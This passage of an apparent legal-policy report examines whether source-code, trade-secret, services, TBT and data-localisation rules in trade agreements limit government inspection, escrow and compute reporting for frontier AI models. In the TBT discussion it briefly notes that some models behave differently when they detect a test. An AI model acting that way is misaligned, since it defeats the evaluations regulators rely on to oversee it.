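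This argument is weaker than it seems, because even on the wider reading, the first paragraph would still ban permanent filing of source code, transfers to local companies, demands by bodies that are not regulators, and inspections without safeguards. Those practices led governments to negotiate the clause. China's rule would still breach the paragraph because it required banks' suppliers to file code in advance, rather than open it for an identifiable inspection.

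According to the Canada Gazette, the USMCA's financial services chapter bars a state from requiring local servers if its financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access" to the information they need. The negotiators therefore knew how to describe permanent access, but they chose the word "specific" for source code. A live connection to a developer's code repository, or a rule that every developer must upload each new version, would be very hard to defend as a specific inspection.

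Later agreements support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The UK-Ukraine text has almost the same list without the word "specific", which suggests that its drafters thought the word might cause trouble. But a later treaty between two countries outside the USMCA is little evidence of what the United States, Canada and Mexico meant in 2018.

A scheduled inspection of a named model is more likely than not to fall within the USMCA exception, while continuous access probably does not, though no panel has decided the point. A legislature could make the exception more likely to apply by requiring the regulator to issue a separate order for each inspection that names the model, the parts of the code it needs and the risk it is examining. Article 92 of the AI Act already works much like this, since the AI Office needs a reason for each evaluation.

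CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, wrote in its comments on the USMCA review that no credible evidence had emerged that existing digital trade rules would constrain "reasonable" changes to American law (CCIA 2025). This is advocacy, and "reasonable" is open to dispute, but the statement would be awkward for a member company that later argued that the source code clause ruled out routine inspection. The same comments propose a commitment not to require disclosure of model weights as a condition of marketing an AI application. The proposal does not mention an exception for inspections, so if the parties adopted it as it stands, weights would have stronger protection than source code has now.

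### Who may do the inspecting

Many proposals for AI oversight depend on private auditors, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. The USMCA exception does not clearly cover private audits. It applies when a regulator requires a company to make its source code available "to the regulatory body". If a statute requires each developer to hire an approved audit firm and show that firm its source code, the code never reaches a regulatory body.

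The regulator could instead hire the auditors and give them its own powers for a particular inspection. It could then reasonably argue that access by its agents is access by the regulator, much as a tax authority may send an outside accountant to examine a company's books. The contract would need to make the auditors answer to the regulator rather than the developer. The audits that Brundage et al. propose would need adapting to fit this arrangement.

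Public bodies can have a similar problem. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes that test models but cannot make rules or impose penalties, so these institutes may not count as a "regulatory body". A ministry could solve this by having a regulator order the access and send the institute's staff as its experts. Jones and her co-authors identify the same gap in the UK-Ukraine text, where local authorities and other public offices may fall outside the exception.

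That text goes further than the USMCA by allowing a "designated conformity assessment body operating in a Party's territory" to require the code. Jones and her co-authors object that the agreement does not define the term, which leaves private AI auditors unsure whether they qualify. This uncertainty seems fairly easy to reduce. "Designated" implies a formal act by the state, so a government could pass rules for frontier models, designate qualified firms and make them check models against those rules. An auditor that the developer picks, and that writes a general opinion on the company's safety culture, is much less likely to qualify, as is a foreign audit firm with no operations in either country.

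Even the newer exceptions leave out other people who might want to examine a system, such as the consumer organisations, workers' representatives, and parties to arbitration or mediation that Jones and colleagues mention. A law that gave independent researchers a right to read source code would therefore be risky under most of these agreements, though a law that only let them query the model would not be.

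### What the state must do to protect the code

The USMCA makes access "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure". These safeguards are part of the exception, so a law without any would probably breach the clause even if nothing leaked. A footnote adds that disclosure to the regulator must not harm the code's status as a trade secret. In many legal systems, a company can lose that status if it fails to keep the information secret. Without the footnote, a rival might argue that showing the code to officials counted as such a failure.

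None of the exceptions sets a technical standard or specifies whether inspectors may take notes, copy files or use their own laptops. A regulator would have a strong case if it limited access to a secure room on the developer's premises, logged what its staff opened and punished leaks. Its case would be weaker if it kept copies on an ordinary government network, especially for software that foreign intelligence services want to steal.

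The meaning of "unauthorised" is also not entirely clear. Suppose Country A's law allows the inspectors to share source code with its intelligence agency or a state-owned AI company. Domestic law would authorise the disclosure, but a panel would be unlikely to accept that a state can meet its duty by authorising the transfers the clause exists to prevent. The law should therefore limit who may see the code and what they may do with it.

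### Two carve-outs outside the clause

The digital trade chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA do not apply to government procurement. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (2023) also excludes procurement from its source code article. A government that buys access to a frontier model can therefore make inspection a term of the contract, and it may have considerable bargaining power if it is a large customer. The exclusion does not help with developers that sell nothing to the government. Jones and colleagues also warn that it may not cover a company further down the supply chain, such as a model developer whose system a contractor has built into its own product.

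The second carve-out looks much more powerful. The CPTPP and USMCA chapters also exclude "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party" and measures related to that information, "including measures related to its collection". A regulator that reads a developer's source code is collecting information. On a literal reading, the whole chapter would not apply to the inspection, and the regulator would not need the exception for specific inspections.

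A panel would probably reject that reading. Nearly every government demand for source code could count as the collection of information, so the carve-out would limit the ban to little more than forced transfers to private companies. It would also make the USMCA's detailed exception for regulators pointless. International tribunals avoid interpretations that deprive a clause of effect, a principle the WTO's Appellate Body applied in its first case, in 1996. The carve-out makes more sense as protection for the state's own records and data. The Canada Gazette uses it this way when explaining that the ban on local storage rules does not cover government information.

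The UK-Ukraine agreement avoids the difficulty because its carve-out for government information applies to the articles on data transfers and server location, but not to the article on source code.

### Agreements without a clause, and a new American version

Some digital trade agreements do not limit demands for source code. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a pact among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries including China, Japan and Australia, has no source code clause, and its electronic commerce chapter is outside the pact's dispute settlement system. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has no source code clause either, and neither does the Agreement on Electronic Commerce that a large group of WTO members negotiated.

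The WTO text omitted a source code clause after the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023. The United States wanted room to regulate AI and other digital technologies, according to Jones and colleagues. They add that New Zealand stopped negotiating source code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP's version did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. New Zealand kept the clause out of its agreement with the United Kingdom, but accepted one with a wide exception for regulators in its 2023 agreement with the EU.

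Joining an agreement that has no source code clause, such as RCEP, does not release a country from a clause in another agreement. Japan, Australia and Singapore belong to both RCEP and the CPTPP, so each must still honour the CPTPP's ban in its dealings with the others.

The United States has since returned to source code in its bilateral agreements on "reciprocal trade", which the Trump administration began signing in 2025. Malaysia's agreement, signed that October, stops it from making American companies transfer or give access to technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. "Other proprietary knowledge" covers model weights far more easily than "source code" does, so Malaysia could not rely on the argument that weights are different from code. The obligation binds only Malaysia. The agreements differ, and a government that has signed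 one needs to check whether it includes an exception for inspections. Without one, the government would have to rely on whatever treaty-wide exceptions the agreement contains.

### Why the old text matters to Britain

When the United Kingdom joined the CPTPP in December 2024, it had to accept a source code clause that other countries had written nine years earlier. It had already made agreements with Japan, Australia and Singapore, all CPTPP members, with wider exceptions that allow regulators to see source code. A British inspection law applied to a Singaporean company could therefore comply with the UK-Singapore agreement and still breach the CPTPP.

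Britain could argue that its right to inspect Singaporean software survived the CPTPP, because in the opening chapter the parties affirm their existing rights and obligations towards each other. But an exception in one treaty normally means only that the treaty does not forbid something, not that the state has a right to do it under every other treaty. The two texts don't strictly conflict, because Britain can comply with both by not asking for the code. If a panel did find a conflict, the later treaty, which for Britain is the CPTPP, would prevail under the general rule in the Vienna Convention.

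Britain's immediate exposure is small, because the clause does not protect American parent companies and British developers cannot use it against their own government. The exposure would grow if a frontier developer based itself or its code-owning subsidiary in Canada, Japan or Singapore. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, but they face the same constraint.

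### Country A under three treaties

The differences matter most if Country A's inspectors insist on reading Developer F's inference code during the 30 days before release.

If the CPTPP governed the case, Country A would probably breach the clause. Country A could order F to change the code but not to show it. Its inspectors could still do much of their work through a tool that hides the program, though they would have to trust that F had built it honestly.

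The inspection would probably be lawful under the USMCA if Country A redrafted parts of its law. Each inspection concerns one model and has a start and an end, so it fits the better reading of "specific". But the law does not limit what inspectors may write down or whom they may tell, and without safeguards it would fall outside the exception. Government inspectors would also have to do the work or closely direct it. The UK-Ukraine text would let Country A designate a private assessor instead and would avoid the dispute over "specific", but Country A would still have to add rules to prevent leaks.

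Escrow is harder to require under all three agreements, because Country A would want the inference code along with the weights. The CPTPP has no exception for a compulsory deposit. The USMCA's exception covers code that a company makes available to a regulator for a specific inspection, not code that a custodian stores in case someone needs it later. The UK-Ukraine wording, "in furtherance of" an inspection, is looser and might cover a copy that the regulator keeps sealed until it has finished its checks, but probably not one that stays in escrow for as long as F sells the model.

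Country A could avoid most of this by requiring F to keep a complete copy of each released version, including the inference code, on F's own premises. This would not require F to transfer the code or give anyone access to it, so none of the three bans applies. Under the USMCA or the UK-Ukraine text, a regulator could then demand to see that copy when it opened an inspection. Under the CPTPP, it would have to argue that the later demand was part of an ordinary investigation rather than a condition of sale. In each case Country A would still depend on F's cooperation, which escrow is supposed to make unnecessary.

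## Do trade-secret commitments stop a regulator from demanding confidential information?

If a source code clause doesn't cover a developer's weights, the developer can still argue that they are a trade secret. American companies may need this argument more than others because the EU has no source code clause with the United States. Both belong to the WTO, however, which requires its members to protect confidential business information. The WTO rules and similar ones in regional agreements are unlikely to stop a regulator from demanding a trade secret, but they limit what the state may do with it afterwards.

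### What counts as a trade secret

Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, protects information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The USMCA's intellectual property chapter defines trade secrets in nearly the same way, but also accepts potential commercial value.

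The weights of a closed model easily meet these conditions. Customers can query the model but cannot download it, and a rival with a copy could offer the same product without paying to train it. Once a company publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, though the way it produced them may still be.

Training methods qualify in part. Many of their components appear in published papers, but Article 39 also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components, which fairly describes a training recipe. Whether training data qualifies is more doubtful. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, think the conditions generally fit bounded know-how better than sprawling collections of material from public sources. A developer's choices about what data to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest look more like know-how.

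Compute figures have the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. A rival can use the number of operations in a training run to estimate what the run cost and, with the model's test scores, how efficient the developer's methods are. That has some value, but outsiders already publish compute estimates for many models. A precise figure for an unreleased model is more sensitive, because it could help rivals guess what the company will sell next.

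### Does a compulsory demand breach Article 39?

Under Article 39.2, holders of secret information must be able to prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without their consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Developer F's home state could argue that Country A's inspectors are "others" and that F has not consented to their acquiring its information. A footnote lists some dishonest practices but introduces them with "at least", so a panel could add compulsory disclosure to the list.

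The phrase "honest commercial practices" weakens this argument. The footnote's examples are breach of contract, breach of confidence, inducing either breach, and acquiring a secret while knowing of such conduct or being grossly negligent in not knowing. These are mostly things that competitors and disloyal employees do. Article 39 also describes its protection as part of the law against unfair competition, and an inspector who openly demands information under a published statute is not competing with the developer.

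Jones and colleagues also argue more generally that intellectual property rights are private rights and do not interfere with a state's ability to regulate. They cite the WTO dispute over Australia's plain packaging law, which bans logos on cigarette packets. The Appellate Body upheld the law in 2020 because a trademark lets its owner stop others from using the mark but does not confer a right to use it. The parallel is imperfect because AI inspectors would learn the secret itself, while Australia's officials acquired nothing from the tobacco companies.

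Other parts of TRIPS assume that states can compel disclosure. Article 43 lets a court order a party to produce evidence, subject in appropriate cases to conditions that protect confidential information. Later trade agreements also support this reading. If Article 39 had already barred governments from demanding valuable secrets, negotiators would have had little reason to write source code clauses twenty years later.

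EU law treats secrecy in much the same way. Margoni and King call it a conditional constraint, not an absolute bar, because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosures that EU law requires or allows. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 case in which a consumer who had failed an automated credit check wanted to know how it worked. The EU's Court of Justice held that the credit-scoring company could not refuse just by invoking trade secrecy. It had to show the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the consumer's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. The case concerned data protection and would not bind a WTO panel, but the court's solution works only if a public body may see the secret.

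A panel would therefore probably reject the claim that Article 39 forbids compulsory inspection, although none appears to have decided the point. A panel might decide differently if the inspection were a pretext. If Country A's inspectors worked for a state-owned AI company, or passed F's training methods to one, they would be acquiring a competitor's secrets for commercial use. The USMCA names state-owned enterprises, but not regulators, among the "others" that a company must be able to stop.

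### The rule on test data

Article 39.3 is the one TRIPS rule about secrets that a company must submit to a regulator before it can sell a product. It applies when a government requires undisclosed test or other data as a condition of approving drugs or farm chemicals that use new chemical entities, if producing the data took considerable effort. The government must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also protect them against disclosure, unless disclosure is "necessary to protect the public" or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

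A frontier model is neither a drug nor a farm chemical, so Article 39.3 does not cover its safety tests. The article might cover data about a model in one unusual case, where a drug company used the model to develop a new medicine and the regulator required the data before approving the medicine.

The rule still matters for AI because the negotiators took it for granted that governments could make companies hand over costly secrets before release. They regulated what governments did with those secrets afterward. Article 39.3 begins "Members, when requiring", which treats the power to require data as already existing. A developer might argue that the article is a special permission for two industries, so that compulsory submission is unlawful everywhere else, but the text does not grant permission.

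TRIPS therefore protects a pesticide company's toxicology results more explicitly than an AI developer's weights. Governments could choose to apply the same standard to both. Under the exception for protecting the public, a regulator could warn people that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, even if the finding came from confidential tests. Publishing the weights would be hard to justify under that exception, because it would give everyone the dangerous capability.

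### Officials who leak, and assessors who learn too much

Article 20.77 of the USMCA requires each country to prohibit central government officials from disclosing trade secrets that companies submit in civil, criminal or regulatory proceedings, if the disclosure is unauthorized and outside the scope of their duties. The penalties must be strong enough to deter leaks and include fines, suspension or dismissal, and imprisonment. The United States Trade Representative's *Modernizing NAFTA into a 21st Century Trade Agreement* (2019) describes the rule as one of several protections against misappropriation. Like Article 39.3, the rule would make little sense if regulators could not demand secrets.

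The rule has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only the central level of government, so it would not apply to an official of California or Ontario. It does not mention contractors, although another article requires criminal penalties for anyone who wilfully misappropriates a trade secret. Its title refers to "disclosure or use", but its text requires a ban only on disclosure. Other laws would have to cover an official who used a developer's methods to start a company without disclosing them.

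The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the information that conformity assessors may require to what they need to assess conformity and set fees. They must also keep information about foreign products as confidential as information about domestic ones, in a way that protects legitimate commercial interests. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that customers reach over the internet. Where it does apply, it gives a developer a better argument against excessive requests than Article 39 does, because it limits how much information the state may request. For example, a regulator that needed only test results would struggle to justify taking a full copy of the weights.

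### How the EU protects what it collects

Article 78 of the AI Act is the closest existing template for frontier AI inspections. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*, a year before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". This wording covers outside experts and would probably cover a private custodian if the EU created one.

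These bodies must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Exceptions taken from the Trade Secrets Directive cover disclosures such as whistleblowing.

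The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights and hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission may ask to access. This removes most of the doubt about what Article 92's "technical means" include, unless a court finds that the regulation goes beyond the Act. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and it may end the appointment if those arrangements become inadequate.

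The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense because a developer that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them. But a company would also use access logs to discover that an inspector had copied something. An independent log, which the developer could see only after the evaluation or a suspected leak, would address both concerns.

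A company facing a fine can see the Commission's full file only through outside advisers, a rule that resembles the "confidentiality rings" of competition law. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites *RegioJet*, in which the Court of Justice accepted the use of such rings in national courts. The Commission can also require companies to justify their claims of secrecy document by document. If it decides that an overriding interest favours disclosure, the company has a week to object before the Commission can make a formal decision.

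Making companies justify their secrecy claims is sensible. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that these claims should not be accepted without scrutiny, because firms can use trade secrecy to hide bad decisions as well as good ideas. They focus mainly on systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. Jones and her co-authors report that frontier developers fear bad publicity from audits as well as the loss of secrets, which gives them a similar incentive.

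### Escrow and leaks that cannot be undone

The duty to delete data suits an inspection that ends, but escrow requires keeping a copy. Country A would therefore need a different rule, such as deleting F's weights a fixed time after F withdraws the model from sale. Country A's custodian would also hold several developers' weights, making it an unusually attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

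Companies and courts can do little after a model's weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Courts can order a thief to stop using a secret and to pay damages, but they cannot retrieve every copy. People who download the weights without reason to suspect a breach may not be liable, and the secret loses its legal protection once it is generally known in the industry. A leak also creates a safety problem, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

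Encryption reduces the risk if the custodian does not hold the complete key, because a thief who broke into the vault would find only encrypted files. Country A could split the key among F, the regulator and a court so that any two of them could open the deposit. The regulator and the court could then act without F's cooperation, but neither could act alone. In the standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one party cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

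This protection ends when inspectors run the model, because they must first decrypt the deposited weights. They would need a computing facility about as secure as the developer's own, with no outside connection, two people present for any access, and strict limits on what could leave the building. Few governments have a facility that could run a frontier model under those conditions. The large cloud companies have the chips, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models or own stakes in companies that do. Storing F's weights with one of them would greatly strengthen the honest-commercial-practices argument.

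If hackers steal F's secrets from the custodian anyway, the theft does not automatically put Country A in breach of Article 39.2, which requires it to give F legal means to protect its secrets, not to guarantee that nobody will steal them. Country A would be more likely to be in breach if its law made the custodian immune from F's claims. If an official sold the weights, the state would not breach Article 20.77 of the USMCA if its law prohibited the sale and provided serious penalties. The conformity assessment rule is stricter. It requires that confidentiality actually be respected, so a panel might treat careless security as a breach in itself.

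None of these rules would necessarily compensate F fully, since trade rulings rarely cover past losses and a custodian might have far less money than the weights were worth. F could try to recover the rest through an investment claim. A state serious about escrow would need to accept liability for leaks itself and report them immediately, so that the developer could change its passwords, warn customers and watch for copies.

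### Receiving compute figures and publishing them

Trade-secret rules are least likely to interfere with Country A's quarterly compute reports, as long as the regulator keeps them confidential. Under the AI Act, as Margoni and King explain, developers give regulators technical documentation, including compute figures, in confidence. Developers give a narrower set of information to companies that build on their models, and publish only a summary of their training data.

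Publication is riskier than confidential reporting because it deliberately ends the secrecy. Article 20.77 would not help a developer, because an official who publishes a figure under a statute has authority to do so. Article 39.2 supports a more plausible claim, especially if Country A had collected the figures in confidence and later published them, which would resemble a breach of confidence. If the law had required publication from the start, F would have to argue that it had lost the ability to keep its secret at all. That argument is stronger than any F has against confidential reporting, but F would still need to show that the publication was contrary to honest commercial practices.

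Country A could avoid most of this dispute by publishing ranges instead of exact figures. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A listed model has probably passed the Act's compute threshold, but the list doesn't show by how much. Ranges would similarly let the public see which models are large enough to need scrutiny without revealing much to rivals about how efficiently F trains them.

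## Could rules on services, product standards and data location catch escrow or compute thresholds?

Source code clauses and trade-secret rules protect information. Trade agreements also have rules that protect access to markets, and these can apply even if an inspector learns nothing secret. The WTO's rules of this kind bind the United States, the EU and China, so the US government could use them, but not a source code clause, to challenge the AI Act on behalf of a Californian developer.

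### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO's rules on goods cover every product automatically, but the most demanding obligations in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) apply only to the sectors that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments.

WTO members have discussed electronic commerce since 1998 without settling which agreement covers software that a customer downloads. Regional agreements work around the problem by protecting "digital products". Under a footnote in the USMCA text published by the International Trade Administration, the definition of that term does not reflect any party's view on whether digital products are goods or services. Burri observes in *Digital Trade: New Design Elements in Preferential Trade Agreements* that such clauses avoid some of the problems of classification under the GATS.

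A model offered online is easier to classify. Developer F's servers process the customer's request and return an answer, which is a service in the ordinary sense, like remote data processing. A model that customers download and run themselves is closer to packaged software, so its status is less certain. If a manufacturer builds a model into a car, a robot or a medical scanner, the product that crosses the border is a good. A law covering all of these would have to comply with the agreements on both goods and services, because the Appellate Body held in 1997 that one measure can affect trade in both.

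### A quota or a quality rule?

Many WTO members listed computer services in their schedules in the 1990s. Country A could argue that it never meant to open a market for AI, but China's similar argument about sound recordings failed. A panel would probably treat a hosted model as a form of data processing. Whether the original listing covers AI matters less under many regional agreements, which, as Burri explains, cover every service sector that a party has not explicitly excluded.

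Article XVI of the GATS, on market access, forbids six kinds of limit in any sector a member has listed in its schedule, unless the schedule reserves them. Four are caps on quantity: the number of suppliers, the value of their transactions, the volume of their operations or output, and the number of people they employ. The other two concern a supplier's legal form and foreign ownership. A rule requiring inspection before release is a quality rule and falls outside all six, because any number of companies may release any number of models, provided that each model passes.

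F's home state would cite the online gambling case that the United States lost in 2005. American law banned foreign gambling websites without setting a numerical limit, and the Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero. The same reasoning could apply if Country A prohibited every model above a certain size, however safe, or let its regulator approve only five models a year. An ordinary backlog is different because a shortage of inspectors would delay releases, but the law would not cap their number.

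A backlog could still breach Article VI, on domestic regulation. In listed sectors, a member must administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and must decide on applications within a reasonable time. Thirty days looks reasonable for a major new model, but less so if every small update starts a new thirty-day period.

Article VI also required members to negotiate a rule that licensing requirements be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Members have never agreed on such a rule for all services. Until they do, a complainant has to show that a requirement is excessive, that it undermines a commitment, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the member made the commitment. F's home state could easily prove the last point, since few trade negotiators in 1994 anticipated white-box access. It would struggle to show that inspecting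 a dangerous model is excessive. Escrow is harder to defend, because holding a copy of the model does little for the quality of the service that customers receive. About seventy members have accepted further licensing rules since 2021, but these require objective and transparent criteria, not proof of necessity.

GATS rules on market access or domestic regulation are therefore very unlikely to defeat pre-release inspection. The USMCA forbids charges connected with importing digital products electronically but permits internal charges, so Country A should charge domestic and foreign developers alike for inspections.

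### Products with AI inside

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory requirements for products and the procedures for checking that products meet them. Under Article 2.2, a requirement must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. Legitimate objectives listed in the article include national security and human health or safety. Under Article 5.1, checks must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product meets the requirements.

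A panel looks at how much the measure contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade and how serious the risks are. It then usually compares the measure with alternatives that the complainant proposes. An alternative helps the complainant only if it is reasonably available, restricts trade less and contributes as much to the objective. Australia's plain packaging law for tobacco survived this test. The complainants proposed alternatives such as higher tobacco taxes and a higher minimum purchase age, but failed to prove that plain packaging was more trade-restrictive than necessary.

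If Country A applied its law to household robots that run F's model, F's home state would propose black-box tests as a less restrictive alternative to inspection. Country A could answer that some models behave differently when they detect a test. Instead of escrow, the home state would propose that F keep a sealed copy on its own premises, and Country A would have to explain what its own copy adds. It could say that a developer might refuse access in an emergency or go bankrupt, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate in advance. A TBT claim against the inspection of robots would probably fail, but one against escrow would have a reasonable chance.

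The CPTPP copies these TBT articles into its chapter on goods, but a party cannot bring a CPTPP case that rests on them alone, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018). The party would have to go to the WTO or add another claim. Under the chapter's own rules, a country that relies on outside inspection bodies may not require them to have a local office, though it may reserve the inspection of a specific product for government bodies. Companies should normally have at least six months between a new requirement's publication and the date it takes effect. A government that rushed through an inspection law after an incident would need to show that waiting would defeat the law's purpose.

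### When a neutral threshold discriminates

Country A's compute threshold applies to developers of any nationality. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so in almost any other country a high threshold will catch mainly foreign companies. Trade law can treat a rule like this as discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate.

The American rules on labelling beef and pork by origin discriminated against imported livestock, even though they applied to domestic and imported animals alike. Meat processors had to keep animals of different origins apart and track them, and the cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 2012, and Congress repealed the rules in 2015, before Canada or Mexico retaliated.

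The GATS has a similar test for services. Treatment that is identical on paper still counts as less favourable if it "modifies the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic suppliers. A panel would first ask whether the regulated and unregulated services compete closely enough to be "like". It would then compare how the law treats the foreign services as a group with how it treats the domestic ones.

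Suppose Country A sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Five foreign developers exceed it, while the country's only sizeable developer trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25. If customers choose freely among all six, a panel would probably find the services alike, and the whole burden falls on the foreign developers. Country A would reply that they bear it because of their size, not their origin. A 2005 Appellate Body ruling supports that reply. The Dominican Republic required every cigarette company to post the same bond, and the Appellate Body found no discrimination, because the bond cost one importer more per packet only because it sold fewer packets. Later rulings have weakened this argument by focusing mainly on whether the measure itself causes the disadvantage.

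The treaties differ on when a panel can consider a state's legitimate reasons for a threshold. Under the TBT agreement, a panel considers them as part of the discrimination test. The United States lost a case in 2012 because it had banned clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, to discourage young smokers but exempted menthol cigarettes, mostly American, which young people also smoked. Under the GATS, the Appellate Body held in 2016 that regulatory aims are not part of the discrimination test, so a state has to raise them later under the general exceptions. The CPTPP's services chapter gives states more room because it compares suppliers "in like circumstances", and a footnote allows a panel to consider whether a law distinguishes between them for legitimate public welfare reasons.

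The clauses on digital products add another comparison. A footnote in the USMCA clarifies that products from outside the agreement also count as "other like digital products". Canada could therefore breach the clause by treating an American model less favourably than a French one, even if no Canadian model competes with either. F's critics could object that a hosted model is not a digital product, since customers buy its answers and never receive the program. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, reads the coverage broadly and expects these agreements to affect virtually all commercial activity on the internet.

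Hidden discrimination is a serious risk for any inspection mandate with a threshold. Country A has a reasonable defence if it chose its compute threshold because compute roughly tracks capability, and if it applies the threshold without exemptions. The defence would be much weaker if the legislature had moved the threshold to just above the compute used for the leading domestic developer's largest model, or had exempted state-funded developers whose models posed the same dangers.

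The dispute may also never reach a panel. In 2019 the US Trade Representative concluded under Section 301 that France's digital services tax discriminated against American companies. One reason was that its revenue thresholds, €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, covered mostly large American firms. The United States threatened tariffs on French goods without first winning a case at the WTO.

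### A custodian on national soil

Country A's escrow requirement has a more specific problem because the custodian must be in the country, and some trade agreements forbid governments from making foreign companies store data locally. Burri counts 32 such agreements among the 432 signed between 2000 and 2023.

Article 19.12 of the USMCA forbids a party from requiring a foreign investor or service supplier to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Article 14.13 of the CPTPP contains almost the same ban but, unlike the USMCA, exempts measures that pursue "a legitimate public policy objective". Schweitzer, Saccomanno and Saika (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Next Generation*, note that the 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan also lacks this exception, which leaves a government with only the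 general and security exceptions.

The omission looks deliberate, because the preceding article of the USMCA, Article 19.11 on data transfers, includes an exception for public policy. Like the USMCA, the US-Japan agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019), lets a government require financial companies to use local servers if its regulators cannot access their data abroad, but neither agreement has an equivalent provision for AI regulators.

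Whether the ban covers escrow depends partly on the definition of a computing facility, which is a server or storage device "for processing or storing information for commercial use". Country A could argue that a sealed copy of the weights serves a regulatory purpose, and that F still runs its business from servers at home. DFAT's description of the TPP's version as a promise not to make companies use or build a local data centre supports this reading. F's home state would answer that the weights are commercial information, that a private custodian sells storage commercially, and that F must use that storage or stay out of the market. Both readings are reasonable, but F's seems slightly better if the custodian is a private company.

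Country A's position would be stronger if it held the deposit itself. A government vault is not obviously for commercial use, and the USMCA and CPTPP carve-out for information held "by or on behalf of a Party" fits a state's own records better than it fits source code inspections. Leblond, in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, gives the example of Canadian rules that keep personal information held by public bodies inside Canada. He also notes that "Party" may mean only the national government, so a vault run by a province might not qualify. F could still object that a state should not escape the ban by ordering a company to hand over its data and then calling the data its own.

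Under the CPTPP, Country A could accept that escrow is a localisation measure and defend it as public policy. Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI is surely a legitimate objective, but the restriction must also be no greater than the objective requires, which is harder to show. Leblond cites Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, who doubts that even privacy rules would meet this condition, partly because Canadian law already protected data sent abroad by holding the sending company responsible for it. F could similarly argue that a custodian in a neutral country would be enough. Country A's best answer is that a foreign government might stop that custodian from releasing the weights in a crisis. This is plausible, since in January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though it announced four months later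 that it would rescind the rule.

Local escrow with a private custodian is therefore a serious risk under the USMCA and the US-Japan agreement, and a moderate one under the CPTPP. The United States seems willing to contest this kind of measure. Policy Options reports that the 2026 US list of foreign trade barriers included Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud (computing services under Canadian control). The current USMCA review had not changed the rule by 18 October, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

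China and the other members of RCEP run much less risk of challenges from one another over data localisation rules. James Bacchus, a former member of the WTO's Appellate Body, regrets in *The Digital Decide* that RCEP in effect lets each country judge its own rules, because the other members may not dispute a measure that a country considers necessary for its essential security.

### Encrypted deposits and cryptographic keys

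If F encrypts the weights before depositing them, Country A will want a way to get the key. Several agreements restrict such demands. According to JD Supra's *U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement and U.S.-Japan Trade Agreement Finalized*, the US-Japan agreement bars each government from making a manufacturer or supplier give access to "proprietary information relating to cryptography" as a condition of selling an information technology product, and the USMCA has the same wording. The TPP's version, which the CPTPP kept, specifically mentions private keys for commercial products, as the Cato Institute explains, though it has exceptions.

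These clauses are unlikely to protect the key to an escrow deposit, because they apply to goods and F sells a service. The USMCA annex, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, refers throughout to an "ICT good". The US-Japan agreement also suggests that the clauses cover goods, because it applies the WTO's exceptions for goods to its cryptography article and the exceptions for services to everything else.

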